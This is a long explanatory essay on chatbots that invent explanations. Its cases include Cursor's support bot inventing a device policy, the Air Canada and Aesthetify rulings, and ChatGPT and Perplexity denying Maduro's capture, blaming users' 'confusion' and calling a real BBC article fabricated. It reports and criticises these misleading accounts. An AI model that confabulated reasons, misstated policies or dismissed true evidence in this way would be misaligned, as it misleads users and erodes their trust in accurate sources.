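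In both incidents people searched for something the user had done, partly because a platform's rules are public and most of its malfunctions aren't. A chatbot asked about a ban can draw on the same published rules, but it should still list platform error among the likely causes, since such errors are common. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who wrote in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of the company's content removals may have been errors. That figure covers posts, not accounts, and Meta later reported cutting its enforcement mistakes in the United States by about half. According to the same essay, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

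### What an informed explanation contains

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law on online services, requires platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when they restrict users' posts or close their accounts for breaking the law or the platform's terms. The platform must give the facts and circumstances it relied on, identify the law or contract term it applied, and explain why the user's content violates it. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision, and tell the user how to challenge the outcome through the platform's complaints system, an out-of-court dispute body or the courts.

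If X had sent Vogan such a statement, she might have read that on a certain evening an automated system flagged ten identical messages sent within forty seconds, that X treated them as spam under a named rule, that no employee reviewed the decision, and that she had six months to complain. These details are invented, but each would give her something to contest. She could show that the messages went to colleagues, or that she never sent them.

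OpenAI's June notice would have given her much less information. It referred to the company's terms and policies as a whole and included an appeal button, but it gave no facts and didn't mention automation.

Article 17 requires platforms to be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, so they can withhold some details that would teach spammers how their filters work. It does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Grok's answer included the same concern, suggesting that X might stay vague to avoid tipping off bad actors. This is a sensible reason to withhold a filter's exact threshold, but a weak reason to refuse to name the rule.

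A general-purpose chatbot can reliably help with the last of the four elements, how to complain, because complaint procedures are public. It needs the platform's records to determine which facts the platform relied on, which rule it applied and how it used automation. The most useful thing the chatbot can do for a banned user in the EU is help draft a request for the statement of reasons, and then help the user understand the statement.

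### Meta's own assistant

A platform could connect its own support chatbot to those records. Meta announced an AI support assistant in a March 2026 update to its support blog. The same month, the company said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Months later, the company laid off thousands of staff, some of whom had done that work.

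Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts on September 24, 2026. According to SmarterArticles, which drew on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but did not say which rule. It rejected her appeal within minutes. She could reach only AI chatbots, so she paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription sold with the promise of better support, and got another chatbot. That chatbot closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

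In these reports, the chatbots could end a support request but could not restore an account or transfer Ault to a person. Whatever access they had to Meta's records, they did not tell her what she had done wrong, and they do not appear to have invented a reason. The only theory in the coverage is Ault's. She found suspicious login attempts and a link between her phone number and someone in India, and she suspects a hacker was involved. When The Canadian Press questioned Meta, the company pointed to the blog post about its support tools.

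Meta has defended its moderation more than its assistant. Responding to a New York Times investigation into five wrongful bans, its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had made all five bans. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new system. But Roberts did not give the human error rate, so the 13% figure doesn't establish how many people the new tools wrongly ban. It also doesn't measure whether banned users can find out the reason. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

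One of the five shows why an explanation matters even when the platform has named an offence. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin reports that hackers had taken over her accounts. A person or chatbot trying to explain the ban from Rodney's own posts would have missed this. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Meta acted only after the newspaper stepped in.

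A support chatbot with more access could give better answers, but that access carries risks. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A chatbot that can read moderation files and change account settings can help a locked-out owner, but it can also help someone impersonating that owner. It would be safer to start with read-only access to the statement of reasons, after an identity check. The chatbot would also have to quote that statement accurately, since bots at the software firm Cursor and the airline Air Canada have misstated their companies' rules to customers.

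## Company support bots that invent a policy: Cursor and Air Canada

In April 2025 Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, began logging some customers out when they switched from one computer to another. One of them emailed support to ask why, and a bot called Sam replied. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Cursor had no such policy, but according to eWeek, the bot wrote that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

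### A fault, a rule and an apology

Programmers often work on several machines, and Sam's answer spread quickly on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with developers. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" but cites only reports of users cancelling, and eWeek mentions only threats to cancel. Neither gives the number of users who cancelled.

Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy," according to NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*. He said that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines and that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot". He added that the company had recently changed how it secured sessions, the records that keep a user logged in, and was investigating whether the change had caused problems.

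eWeek reports that Truell later attributed the logouts to a security update. In a comment on Hacker News, he blamed a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. On very slow connections, it created surplus sessions that displaced the real ones. The security change may have introduced the race condition, so both accounts could be true, and in either case nobody at the company had decided to log these customers out.

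When Truell first replied, he didn't know the cause either. Although he had far more information than the bot, he said only that the company was checking whether a recent change was responsible.

eWeek also reports that the company fixed the fault, refunded affected users and now labels support replies that AI writes. The label meets one of the complaints, which Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, put as users hating "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". It would have told customers that no employee wrote Sam's email, but not whether the bot had looked anything up before answering.

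### Why customers believed Sam

When Grok speculated about Cathy Vogan's suspension, a careful reader could object that a chatbot has no access to X's moderation files. Sam's readers had no such reason for doubt, because the email came from Cursor's own support address and they could expect a support department to know its company's rules.

The rule also matched what customers saw. If a subscription covers one device, logging in on a second machine should end the session on the first, so each new logout seemed to confirm the rule. It was also plausible because software companies do sometimes limit devices. The best evidence against it was any customer who could still use two machines without being logged out, but someone writing to support alone doesn't hear from other customers.

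Sam's answer also presented a bug as a deliberate policy. Customers who think software is broken send details and wait for a fix, but once support has called the behaviour intended, they can only comply, pay for a second subscription or leave. This also hurts the company, because a support ticket closed as "expected behavior" gives its engineers no reason to look for a bug.

### The records that would have grounded an answer

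The company's policy list and its incident log both bear on the customer's question, but a missing entry means something different in each. A company writes its own policies, so it can keep a complete list of them. If the list contains no limit on devices, a bot can tell the customer that no such rule exists. An empty incident log doesn't show that nothing is wrong, because faults get into it only after somebody notices them. The log may well have been empty in the first days of the Cursor trouble, like the status page that @grok cited in August 2026 while users were reading gibberish.

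Checking the policy list would therefore have ruled out Sam's explanation but not revealed the right one. To find that, somebody had to examine the customer's session records, which might show that Cursor had opened dozens of sessions within a minute and closed the older ones.

Cursor's staff now work with records of this kind. *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor*, a later company post by Fisher and Hudson, describes connecting the coding assistant to event logs, customer databases, internal troubleshooting guides and past conversations. Fisher and Hudson write that many investigations come down to "bug or expected behavior?", the question Sam got wrong. Staff answer it by comparing the customer's report with the relevant guide. A search for earlier cases must classify the issue as known, possibly known or not found. The agent that reads the logs must give its strongest evidence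 for a suspected cause, along with open questions and checks that could disprove it.

This is a sensible design, especially the "not found" verdict, which lets the model report that it has no answer. But Fisher and Hudson describe a tool for support engineers, who review the result before they send it. They don't say what information the front-line bot can access. Their template for customer replies also understandably leaves out internal details, so a customer may struggle to tell a well-researched reply from an invented one.

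With the policy list in its context and nothing relevant in the log, Sam could have written something like this:

> Cursor has no rule limiting you to one device, so these logouts are not intended. I can't find a reported fault that matches yours, and I don't know the cause. You can see your active sessions in your settings. If you send me the time of the last logout, I will pass this to an engineer.

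The reply doesn't explain the cause, but it would have kept the customer from cancelling over a rule that didn't exist, and it asks for the information an engineer would need.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

By then, Air Canada had already lost a case over its chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The decision quotes the chatbot's answer that bereaved passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

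The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the lower fare on November 17, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Air Canada's chatbot misstated a rule that a customer was about to rely on, whereas Cursor's bot, Sam, invented a rule to explain something that had already happened. Air Canada's bot also may not have confabulated. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the bot worked, so an employee could have written the wrong sentence in advance. Either way, the bot linked to the page with the correct policy, and an answer that quoted that page would have been grounded.

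Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", and gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". A BBC article that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes at length presents Rivers's summary of the argument as something the airline itself said.

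Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and the linked page showed that the statement was wrong.

Air Canada answered the negligence claim by saying that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers said the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable for the same reason. In assessing the loss, he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

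He awarded $650.88 in damages, and with interest and fees Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (Two of the sums in the decision are out by ten dollars each, and on its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

Most customers who read Sam's email would have struggled to meet the last part of this test. A wrong explanation of why a program logs them out wastes their time and frustrates them, but it seldom causes a loss that a tribunal can calculate. The clearest claim would belong to someone who bought a second subscription because Sam had told them that each one covered a single device. That customer would have relied on the invented rule, much as Moffatt did, and would have a receipt showing the amount spent.

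### How far the responsibility reaches

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result on May 12, 2026, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. The case concerned a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. In response to two more questions, it also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany.

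Aesthetify said its contractor had built the bot using only text from the company's website, such as its pages and FAQ answers. Both sides agreed that this text had never called the directors specialists. But the site had at some point advertised other doctors' specialist qualifications, and the bot may have attributed these to the directors. Even when a chatbot is given accurate documents, it can evidently make claims that aren't in them.

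Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, and that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had produced the answer. The court did not need to establish the cause to reach its decision. After the association complained, the company had the bot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally about specialists and a filter that blocked the word. The judges took this as proof that the company controlled what the bot told customers, and therefore considered the bot a technical means of communication like any other software. They prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

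In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice permitted. In May, the same month as the judgment, a Munich regional court went further in LG München I (2026). It treated AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with search results, as Google's own content and held Google directly liable for false statements in them about businesses. Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026) notes that this first-instance ruling may be appealed.

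In June 2025, analysts for the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, though they cited Air Canada as an example of one that had tried. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) still bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that it "autonomously caused the harm". EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the bill's effective date as January 1, 2026. Two business groups had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, and plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

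DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026) found no US decision like those from Hamm and British Columbia. The law firm thinks courts may be moving towards strict liability in effect, meaning liability without proof of negligence. *Moffatt* supports this only loosely, because Rivers did require negligence, though he needed little evidence to find it.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, makes a business as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even when another firm supplies the agent. Businesses must answer accurately about prices, products and rights, and should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Sam's email would be hard to defend under these rules because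 it misdescribed what a subscription included and carried a human name.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot invented a university campus and repeated the claim when the user, Mr. Liang, objected. It then promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives the promised amount as 100,000 yuan, of which Liang claimed 9,999. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that the promise did not express the company's will, that Liang could not reasonably rely on it, and that the company had taken ordinary precautions and displayed clear warnings. Neither side appealed.

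The outcome differs from *Moffatt* partly because the products differed. Air Canada put its bot on its website to tell customers about Air Canada, while the chatbot Liang used answered questions about anything. Liang also showed no loss. But the chatbot's promise of compensation concerned its provider's own obligations, and on that point the two decisions do differ. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, the camera seller who missed a real appeal deadline because a general-purpose chatbot had invented a later one would have a weak claim against the chatbot's maker, particularly if a warning about errors appeared beside the answer.

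## Answers about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026

Early on Saturday, January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife at their home on a military base. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reports that a government plane brought him to New York State the same day. Anyone with a search engine could read about the raid, whereas only X could know why it had suspended Cathy Vogan. WIRED tested four leading AI products that morning, and two denied that the raid had happened.

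### The question and the replies

A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" This wording is from Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the test at length. WIRED used the free, default versions of the chatbots because most people use those.

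ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and wrote that Maduro was still in power. Perplexity, which advertises "real-time answers to any question", replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It added that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. WIRED's executive editor had asked Marcus for comment. A Slashdot commenter wrote that, when asked about recent events, Claude usually either replied that they fell after its January 2025 cutoff and searched once the user told it to, or searched unprompted.

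A chatbot is more likely to go on to search or give a warning if it first says "my training data ends in January 2025" than if it opens with "That didn't happen". After that denial, it has to explain why anybody would ask.

### Telling users why they are confused

ChatGPT attributed the question to "a mix-up with real events" and wrote that confusion can come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity wrote that any sensational claims the user was seeing "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

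Both chatbots were explaining the state of mind of a user they knew only from one typed question. The user hadn't mentioned a headline or a post, so these explanations were confabulations. They were also wrong, since the user had the news right.

They were plausible, though, because there was a lot of misinformation about the raid. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) used a watermark detector to show that some viral pictures of Maduro under guard came from Google's AI tools. NextDraft's *Q and A-holes* mentions a video, supposedly of Venezuelans celebrating, that showed students at a Los Angeles university running in their underwear. But the raid itself was real. The chatbots turned a fair generalisation about why people believe false things into a false statement about one person, much as the camera seller's chatbot did with duplicate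 photos.

If a chatbot says it has no record of an event, the user can look elsewhere, but if it blames misleading headlines, it gives the user a reason to distrust the sources that could correct it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University raised this worry in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), though it did not measure how many people such answers persuade.

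Chatbots had missed big news before. *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (Benton Institute, 2024) describes a test in the hour after Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, when almost all the chatbots tested said he was still running or declined to answer. Grok went further after the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025. Futurism reports that when a user objected that Kirk had been shot through the neck, Grok called the footage "a meme video with edited effects" and wrote that Kirk was fine.

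### How a chatbot decides whether to search

Searching takes time and computing power, so most products don't do it for every question. The routing system decides whether to search based on signals in the question and its context. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the companies don't disclose how their systems work, and the details probably change constantly.

OpenAI documents two web search designs for developers who build on its models. In one, the model always retrieves information from the web before answering. In the other, which OpenAI recommends for new products, the model "can choose to search the web or not" based on the prompt.

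When ChatGPT searches the web, it typically rewrites the user's question as one or more short queries and sends them to a search provider. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that it reviews the results and may then send narrower queries. ChatGPT adds the text it finds to the model's context, and the model writes its answer from that context, often with citations. If ChatGPT had searched when WIRED asked its question, the context would have included that morning's reports.

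Without a search, the model still writes an answer from its weights and the conversation. The answer may not include a notice that no search was run, so the reader's best clue is the lack of citations.

Routing is difficult because a model that decides whether to search has to use its training data to judge whether that data is out of date. A question about tomorrow's weather plainly needs a search, but WIRED's question didn't include "today" or "this morning", and its past tense made it look like a question about history. Training data in which Maduro was still in office would also make the question seem to rest on a false premise, which a chatbot ought to correct. Training data can't be used to distinguish an invented invasion from one that happened six hours ago, because it contains neither.

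Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave WIRED another explanation, that the system had flagged the query as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computation on the question, so the answer may have relied on outdated data. Dwyer's explanation could well be based on evidence, because a company can inspect its own logs. But it doesn't identify what triggered the flag or explain why an answer produced with less computation was so confident.

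### Why old data reads as the present

News articles from 2024 describe Maduro as president in the present tense. A model trained on them learns that claim but not when it stopped being true.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a way to measure where a model's present lies. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and recorded the probability of each possible next verb. "Was" and "were" counted as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The first year in which the past forms became less likely than the others was the model's implied current year. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, it fell within about ten months of the training cutoff on average.

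They then put a different date in the prompt to try to change which year the models treated as the present. When asked what year it was, the models gave the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. A chatbot can therefore state today's date correctly and still write as if it were the year its training data ended. The experiment makes this explanation of ChatGPT's error more plausible but doesn't prove it, because it used small open models and tested verb tense rather than beliefs about Venezuela.

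Stale data also encourages a bad inference, which is that an event this large would have left a record, so an absence of records means it never happened. Bayes' rule shows when the inference works:

odds(event | no record) = odds(event) × P(no record | event) / P(no record | no event)

Suppose a claim about a head of state is as likely to be true as false before the model checks it against its training data. If the claimed event falls well before the training cutoff, the chance of finding no record might be 1% if the event is real and 100% if it is invented. Finding no record then lowers the odds that the event happened from 1:1 to 1:100, so a denial is reasonable. If the event falls after the cutoff, a model without search finds no record either way, and the odds stay at 1:1. A chatbot that denies such an event because it has no record of it is mistaking a gap in its training data for evidence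 that the event didn't happen.

### "Expected behavior" or a product defect

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the ChatGPT version the magazine used. Marcus similarly told the magazine that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past".

The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT WIRED's question on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI probably could not have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concluded that the failure came from inconsistent decisions about when to search. The centre called this "a product defect" because OpenAI and Perplexity advertise live search as a way to keep answers current.

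One correct answer two days later isn't enough to establish this, since OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after WIRED did and thought the company had "apparently already patched" it. Commenters on Slashdot also got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT that afternoon. But growing news coverage could have led ChatGPT to search more often even if OpenAI changed nothing.

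But if there was a patch, it didn't work in every case. In a test published on January 5, Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026) asked chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed that he had and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles but presented the reports as speculative. When later asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and wrote that Trump "is not the sitting US president".

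Republic World attributed the mistake to a training cutoff of August 31, 2025, but Trump had returned to office seven months before that. Either the test ran on an older model, or older text outweighed newer text in the training data, as Willison suspected when Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistake. Some answers drew on news articles and others ignored the news, which suggests that ChatGPT searched the web before answering only some of the messages.

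An accident in November 2025 gives clearer evidence that a missing search can cause this kind of denial. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying Gemini 3 and had forgotten to switch on its search tool, and the model denied that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (The Hans India, 2025) quotes him as saying that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". It dismissed news articles and screenshots as fabrications. Karpathy then turned on search, which left the model's weights unchanged. Storyboard18 reports that Gemini checked the headlines, confirmed the date and apologised.

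ChatGPT said Maduro was in office because its training cutoff preceded his capture and its routing didn't trigger a web search. Both were necessary for the error. The Tow Center has the better case on responsibility, because OpenAI controls the routing and users can't see it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) had promised that ChatGPT "will choose to search the web based on what you ask". The case against Perplexity is even stronger because it sells search.

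The Tow Center is too generous when it calls Perplexity's reply "technically accurate" because of the words "as of late 2025". That date applied only to Maduro's presidency, and the reply gave no date for its claim that there had been no invasion.

A chatbot can say it is unsure when its training data ends before an event and it hasn't searched for news. As one Slashdot commenter pointed out, nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they didn't know about recent events. A company that finds it too expensive to search for every question could still require a search before its chatbot denies that an event happened.

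### Asking Grok for motives before the announcement

A few hours before WIRED's test, footage of explosions in Venezuela was circulating, but Trump had not yet announced anything. Some X users assumed that the United States was responsible and asked Grok to explain, according to an article in The Atlantic excerpted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*. One asked "what is the reason why America is bombing Venezuela". Another asked why Trump was sending airstrikes and whether Venezuela deserved them.

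These questions assumed who the attacker was and asked for its motive. The assumption turned out to be correct, but neither Grok nor the users had an official statement to support it yet. Any specific motive Grok gave would have been a guess based on years of tension between the two countries. A search would not have helped much, because it would mostly have found other people making the same assumption. Grok could have replied that there were reports of explosions, that nobody had claimed responsibility, and that the reasons were therefore unknown.

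A chatbot will explain attacks that never took place if it always accepts a question's premise, and it will deny real ones if it always rejects what it can't find in its training data. Chatbots needed to search to answer WIRED's question. Grok also needed to search to answer the questions it was asked, and then, quite possibly, to admit that the results didn't answer them.

Even after the announcement, news reports could establish what happened more firmly than why. The reasons governments give for military action may not be their real ones. In Republic World's test, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity reported how the US government justified the capture and what the Venezuelan government thought of it. Attributing each reason to whoever gave it is about the best a chatbot can do with a question about motive. The three were less careful when asked whether the United States wanted Venezuela's oil.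 They all answered yes, as did ChatGPT.

### A BBC report that ChatGPT called fabricated

More than three months after the raid, an Australian blogger mentioned it to ChatGPT in passing, and ChatGPT again denied that it had happened. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces the conversation. ChatGPT inferred from missing records that there had been no raid, arguing that such an event "would leave a massive, undeniable trail across global reporting". It conceded that it should have said it wasn't aware of the event and would need to verify it, but then insisted again that there was no credible evidence.

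The blogger listed CNN, NPR, Al Jazeera and other outlets that had covered the capture. ChatGPT suggested that an AI search tool had pieced the list together, that the pages were spoofs, or that years of speculation had made a false story feel true. It asked for the text of an actual article. When the blogger pasted in a BBC report, it replied that this looked like "a fabricated or corrupted article". Its reasons included missing spaces in the byline and the stray word "ADVERTISEMENT", which usually appear when people copy text from a web page.

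By then the answer was in the context and the model generated reasons to reject it, so search routing alone does not explain the failure. Its earlier denials were also in the context, and a model continuing that conversation would tend to stay consistent with them. Some suspicion of pasted text is sensible, because users do paste in forgeries. But ChatGPT critiqued the prose instead of searching for the headline, which would have settled whether the text was genuine.

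Before listing those outlets, the blogger had asked Claude why ChatGPT was behaving this way. Claude answered that ChatGPT seemed to know about recent events in Iran but not about Maduro, and that this might depend on how much training data existed on each topic near the cutoff. The hypothesis is reasonable and Claude worded it tentatively, but it was still a guess about how another chatbot works. The same pattern would appear if ChatGPT had run a search for the Iran question but not for the Maduro one.

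The blog also reprints a column by Abe Gurko, who had a similar argument with ChatGPT in April over who was mayor of New York. ChatGPT kept answering that it was Eric Adams, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on January 1, but it eventually accepted the correction. When Gurko showed it the finished column, it warned him that he could not publish the piece because Adams was the mayor. His correction had become part of the text of one exchange but had not changed the model's weights.

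A chatbot can also give a made-up reason for not searching. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*, a post on Google's developer forum, includes a passage written in the first person as the model. According to this passage, when a user complained that the model hadn't searched, it first attributed this to its architecture's "internal heuristics and cost-efficiency logic". Unless Google puts the routing rules in the context, the model has no more access to them than the user does.

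### Later tests in 2026

In March 2026, the Tom's Guide article *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* gave the three chatbots seven prompts about the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. None denied the war. All three recognised that a "Geneva Accord" in one prompt was fictitious, though the prompt hinted at this by asking what to do "if this accord does not exist".

The errors were in the details. ChatGPT named councils that would choose Iran's next leader and described public reactions, but the reporter could find neither in verified reports. Gemini dated the fall of Syria's president to June 2025 instead of December 2024. Such mistakes are harder for a reader to catch than a flat denial, because the main story is right. The reporter judged Claude the winner of every round.

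The prompts made the need to search obvious, which weakens the apparent evidence of progress since January. Six of the seven contained a date or a word such as "today", and the first was about "the last 48 hours". WIRED's question had no such cue. The reporter also doesn't describe repeating any prompt, so we can't tell from this test how consistently the chatbots would search.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an August experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still in a majority of cases. However, a chatbot that denied every surprising claim would get a perfect score on false stories and still answer WIRED's question wrongly. To measure routing, a tester would have to mix real events from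 the past few hours with invented ones that sound equally likely, ask about both without mentioning a date, and record when the chatbot ran a search. Reliable error rates would also require far more questions than any of these tests used.

OpenAI's help page still says only that ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information. Users who don't want to rely on automatic search can select Search from the tools menu before they ask. If an answer arrives without sources, they can regenerate it with a web search where that option is available.

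## Two audits of chatbot answers about the news

Reporters who tested chatbots on Maduro's capture each used a handful of prompts. In two larger audits, researchers asked chatbots thousands of questions about the news, and the audits' main results seem to conflict. In 2025, journalists at public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they graded. In 2026, a Stanford-led team found that the best chatbots chose the right answer about 95% of the time.

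### Thirty questions in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the 2025 audit with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, and collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches and did not choose them to trip the chatbots up. They included "Who is the Pope?", "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

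Each prompt began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported its claims, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. They rated each answer on each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader".

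They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The most common significant issues were sourcing problems (31% of answers), inaccuracies (20%) and missing context (14%).

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Accuracy problems were about equally common in all four, at 18% to 22%, but 72% of Gemini's answers had serious sourcing problems. Some of these may have come from the way the journalists worded their prompts. When NPR asked Gemini to use NPR's reporting, Gemini wrote that its main points came from NPR but listed 11 sources, none of them NPR's. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was only claiming to follow the instruction. A user who didn't name a news outlet might not have seen this fault. But 42%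 of Gemini's answers linked to no specific page, which leaves any reader unable to check them.

The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, counting extra questions that some broadcasters added on local matters. In the BBC's first round of tests, in December 2024, they had refused 3%. Chatbots can refuse for reasons other than a lack of evidence, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how often they admit that they don't know something. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that a major criminal case was "off-limits", probably because the case involved abuse and set off a safety filter. One BBC journalist did complain that Gemini, in one answer, couldn't manage "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and filled the gap with explanation.

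### Graded answers to "why" questions

For the six worst and six best of the 30 questions, the EBU and BBC give the share of answers that had significant problems other than sourcing. Four of these 12 are "why" questions. Journalists found such problems in 46% of answers about why the United States bombed Yemen, but in 16% of answers about why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, and why Donald Trump wants to buy Greenland. With around 90 answers to each question, the difference is far larger than chance would produce. The Trudeau question is not among the 12.

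So asking why does not by itself make a question hard. The EBU and BBC attributed the problems with the Yemen answers to an intricate timeline with many people involved. The astronauts' delay had one well-documented cause, a spacecraft malfunction. Both percentages include answers that lacked context or presented opinion as fact, so neither is the share of answers that gave a wrong reason.

One of the bad answers about the astronauts resembles ChatGPT's reply about Maduro. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had gone to the International Space Station for eight days and stayed for more than nine months. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why, it replied, "This is a misconception." It wrote that no NASA astronauts were currently stranded, which RTP had not asked, and listed "Possible Reasons for Your Confusion": science fiction films, minor delays on other missions, and misinformation.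 Gemini confabulated these reasons too, and it cited no sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle received much the same answer. RTP's journalists objected that Gemini had blamed the user and cast doubt on a valid question.

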